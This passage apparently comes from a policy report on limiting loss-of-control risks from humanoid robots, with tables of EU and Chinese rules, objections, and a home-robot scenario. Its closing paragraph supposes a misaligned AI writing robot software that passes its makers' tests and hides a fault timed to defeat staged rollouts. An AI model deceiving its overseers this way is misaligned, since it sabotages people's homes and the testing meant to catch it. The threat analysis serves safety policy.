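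China may later adopt binding rules for robots. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to write the standards by 2028, including some on safety and ethics. Mandatory national standards were still at the research stage in August, according to 杨 (2026).

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it address loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
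| EU Machinery Regulation | Due to apply from January 2027 | Partly, because people must be able to correct the machine |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | In use | Yes, for models, with no specific rules for robots |
| ISO standard for self-balancing industrial robots | Committee draft | Apparently not; it covers physical hazards at work |
| ISO 13482 revision for home and care robots | Proposed | Apparently not |
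| Chinese ethics guidelines | Published for reference | Yes, but they don't seem to be binding |
| Chinese standards for humanoids | Mostly in preparation | Unclear |

### Objections to the limits

The first objection is cost. Vermeer and colleagues concede that nearly all limits on combinations of abilities, if not all, would require some economic sacrifice, because the same abilities make a robot useful and dangerous. The size of that sacrifice varies a lot. Updating robots by wire delays new software by a few hours, while banning general AI from their controllers would remove much of the reason to buy a general-purpose robot. The ban might also exclude the best controllers available, since general language models now lead Playground's ranking.

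Countries also compete. *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026) reports that China's government requires local authorities and state-owned companies to test and deploy humanoids in 2026. According to 杨's newspaper, China accounted for 90% of humanoid shipments in 2025. A country that restricted only its own manufacturers might end up importing its robots, which Vermeer and colleagues consider a security risk. Competition is a weaker argument against rules for every robot sold in a country, since foreign companies would have to follow them too. It is strongest against limits on robots in armies and in factories whose products can be exported, because a country can gain an advantage from using those robots without selling any abroad.

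Robots may be hard to inspect because there may be millions of them. Sampling works well for faults that many robots share. If 1% of a company's robots break a rule, inspecting 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if someone has secretly modified ten robots out of 100,000, the same inspection has only a 3% chance of finding any of them. Hardware is also much easier to inspect than software, which can change the next day. China has begun to give each humanoid a permanent identity, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a system that tracks robots from development to recycling. Such a system would help inspectors find a particular robot, but not discover what its model has learned.

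Manufacturers can also avoid a rule by exploiting its definitions. If AGI were banned in controllers, a company could call its model a "household task model", and there is no agreed test to prove otherwise. Under the European Union's July amendment, AI that serves only convenience or automation doesn't count as a safety component, so a company might describe a robot's planner that way. The amendment partly prevents this by counting AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Rules based on what a machine can do to people are harder to avoid than rules based on the maker's label. Limits on speed and force are better still, because an inspector can measure them.

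### A home humanoid under all the limits

Suppose a company sells a 60-kilogram humanoid that cooks, cleans and helps an elderly man who lives alone. It has skilled hands, and it runs a general model on its own computer, so it keeps working when the internet is down. Vermeer and colleagues single out this combination of mobility, dexterity and on-board computing as a possible source of catastrophe if such robots become common.

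Their limits would rule out the product if applied strictly. The ban on AGI in controllers would remove the planner if its model was general enough to count as AGI. Moving the planner to a server wouldn't help unless regulators accepted the server as an authorised source of wireless commands. The man would be left with a much safer machine that did a fixed list of chores, and he might not want it.

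A government might therefore allow the general planner and apply all the other limits. Cutting the robot's top walking speed from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second would reduce its energy in a collision from about 68 joules to 7.5. The lower speed wouldn't soften the impact if the robot fell, or stop it from leaving the gas on or giving the man the wrong pills. Least functionality also helps less than usual, because the robot has to do whatever the household needs, and hands that can load a dishwasher can also pick up a knife.

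For premise 3, the robot would have a remote stop and a small, separate controller to lower it safely to the floor. It would also need confirmation before it used the cooker, gave out medicine or unlocked the front door. At 20 requests a day, it would ask 7,300 times in a year, and if every request had been reasonable, the man would probably be saying yes without listening by then. Someone outside the home could review the riskiest requests, but they would need access to what the robot saw and heard there.

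| Premise | What the limits would do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Conflicting aims | Tests before sale and after major updates; no training to increase attachment | Aims that the tests don't reveal |
| 2. Physical reach | Lower speed and force; no weapons | Poisoning, fire, and harm from many robots at once |
| 3. Failure to stop it | Remote stop, wired updates, human confirmation | Careless approval, tampering, and misuse of authorised access |
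| 4. Survival without people | Human work in repairs, parts and power | Any disaster that happens before the robots need repairs |

The hardest remaining risk to prevent comes from the company's own access to the robots. The rules on wireless signals and updates keep out strangers, but they offer no protection if whoever is authorised to change the robots can't be trusted. If a misaligned AI wrote the company's software and the staff approved it because it passed their tests, the update would arrive by wire at authorised stations in 100,000 homes. Sending each update to 1,000 homes first and waiting a month would catch a fault that appeared early, but not one designed to appear only after every robot had the update.
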